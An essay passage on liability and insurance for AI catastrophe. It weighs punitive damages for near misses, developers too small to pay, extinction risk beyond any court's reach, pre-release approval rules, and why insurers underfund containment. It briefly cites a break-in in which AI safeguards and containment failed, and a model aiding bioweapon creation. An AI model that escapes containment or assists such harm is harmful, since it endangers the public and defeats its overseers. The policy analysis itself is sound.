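Suppose a way of testing AI agents has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but a developer with only $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $5 million. Suppose the same testing also has a one in 20 chance each year of causing a small break-in that leads to a lawsuit. If the court added $1.9 billion to the ordinary damages for the break-in, the developer's expected loss would rise by $95 million a year, to the full $100 million.

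A court would have to estimate those probabilities from a single break-in, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too large. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout also doubts that every uninsurable danger has a smaller accident that reliably signals it. A model might help someone make a biological weapon without ever having caused a minor incident of that kind.

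American courts would probably reduce such an award, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. German law does not provide for punitive damages. The award would also normally go to the victims of the near miss. It would make developers more careful, but it would not create a fund for a later catastrophe.

### Harms that money cannot repair

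After an ordinary accident, victims' families can at least claim compensation. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there might be no court to hear a claim and no insurer to pay it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that even governments are judgment-proof against a threat to human survival, meaning that they could not pay the damages. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI was 5 per cent.

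A developer that would not survive the catastrophe loses nothing more if the law doubles the damages. On this argument, only rules that apply before the harm occurs can influence such risks. A government could limit what developers may build, prohibit some systems, or require approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would. Hunting law has such rules, since no insurance policy, however large, entitles a hunter to shoot where doing so would endanger human life. But approval works only if officials recognise the danger in time, and they may find it as hard to judge as insurers do.

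Insurance can still help indirectly, as Weil argues, because the precautions that prevent ordinary losses also make a catastrophe less likely. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also lead to a catastrophe.

Some safety measures reduce both insurable losses and the risk of catastrophe, but an insurer benefits financially only from avoiding losses it would have to pay. Suppose a containment system costs $15 million a year and prevents $5 million a year in insurable losses. It also reduces the yearly chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by one in a million, which is worth $16 million a year on average. Society gains $21 million a year from a system that costs $15 million. The insurer would save only slightly more than $5 million, so it has no financial reason to insist on the system, though a regulator could still require it.
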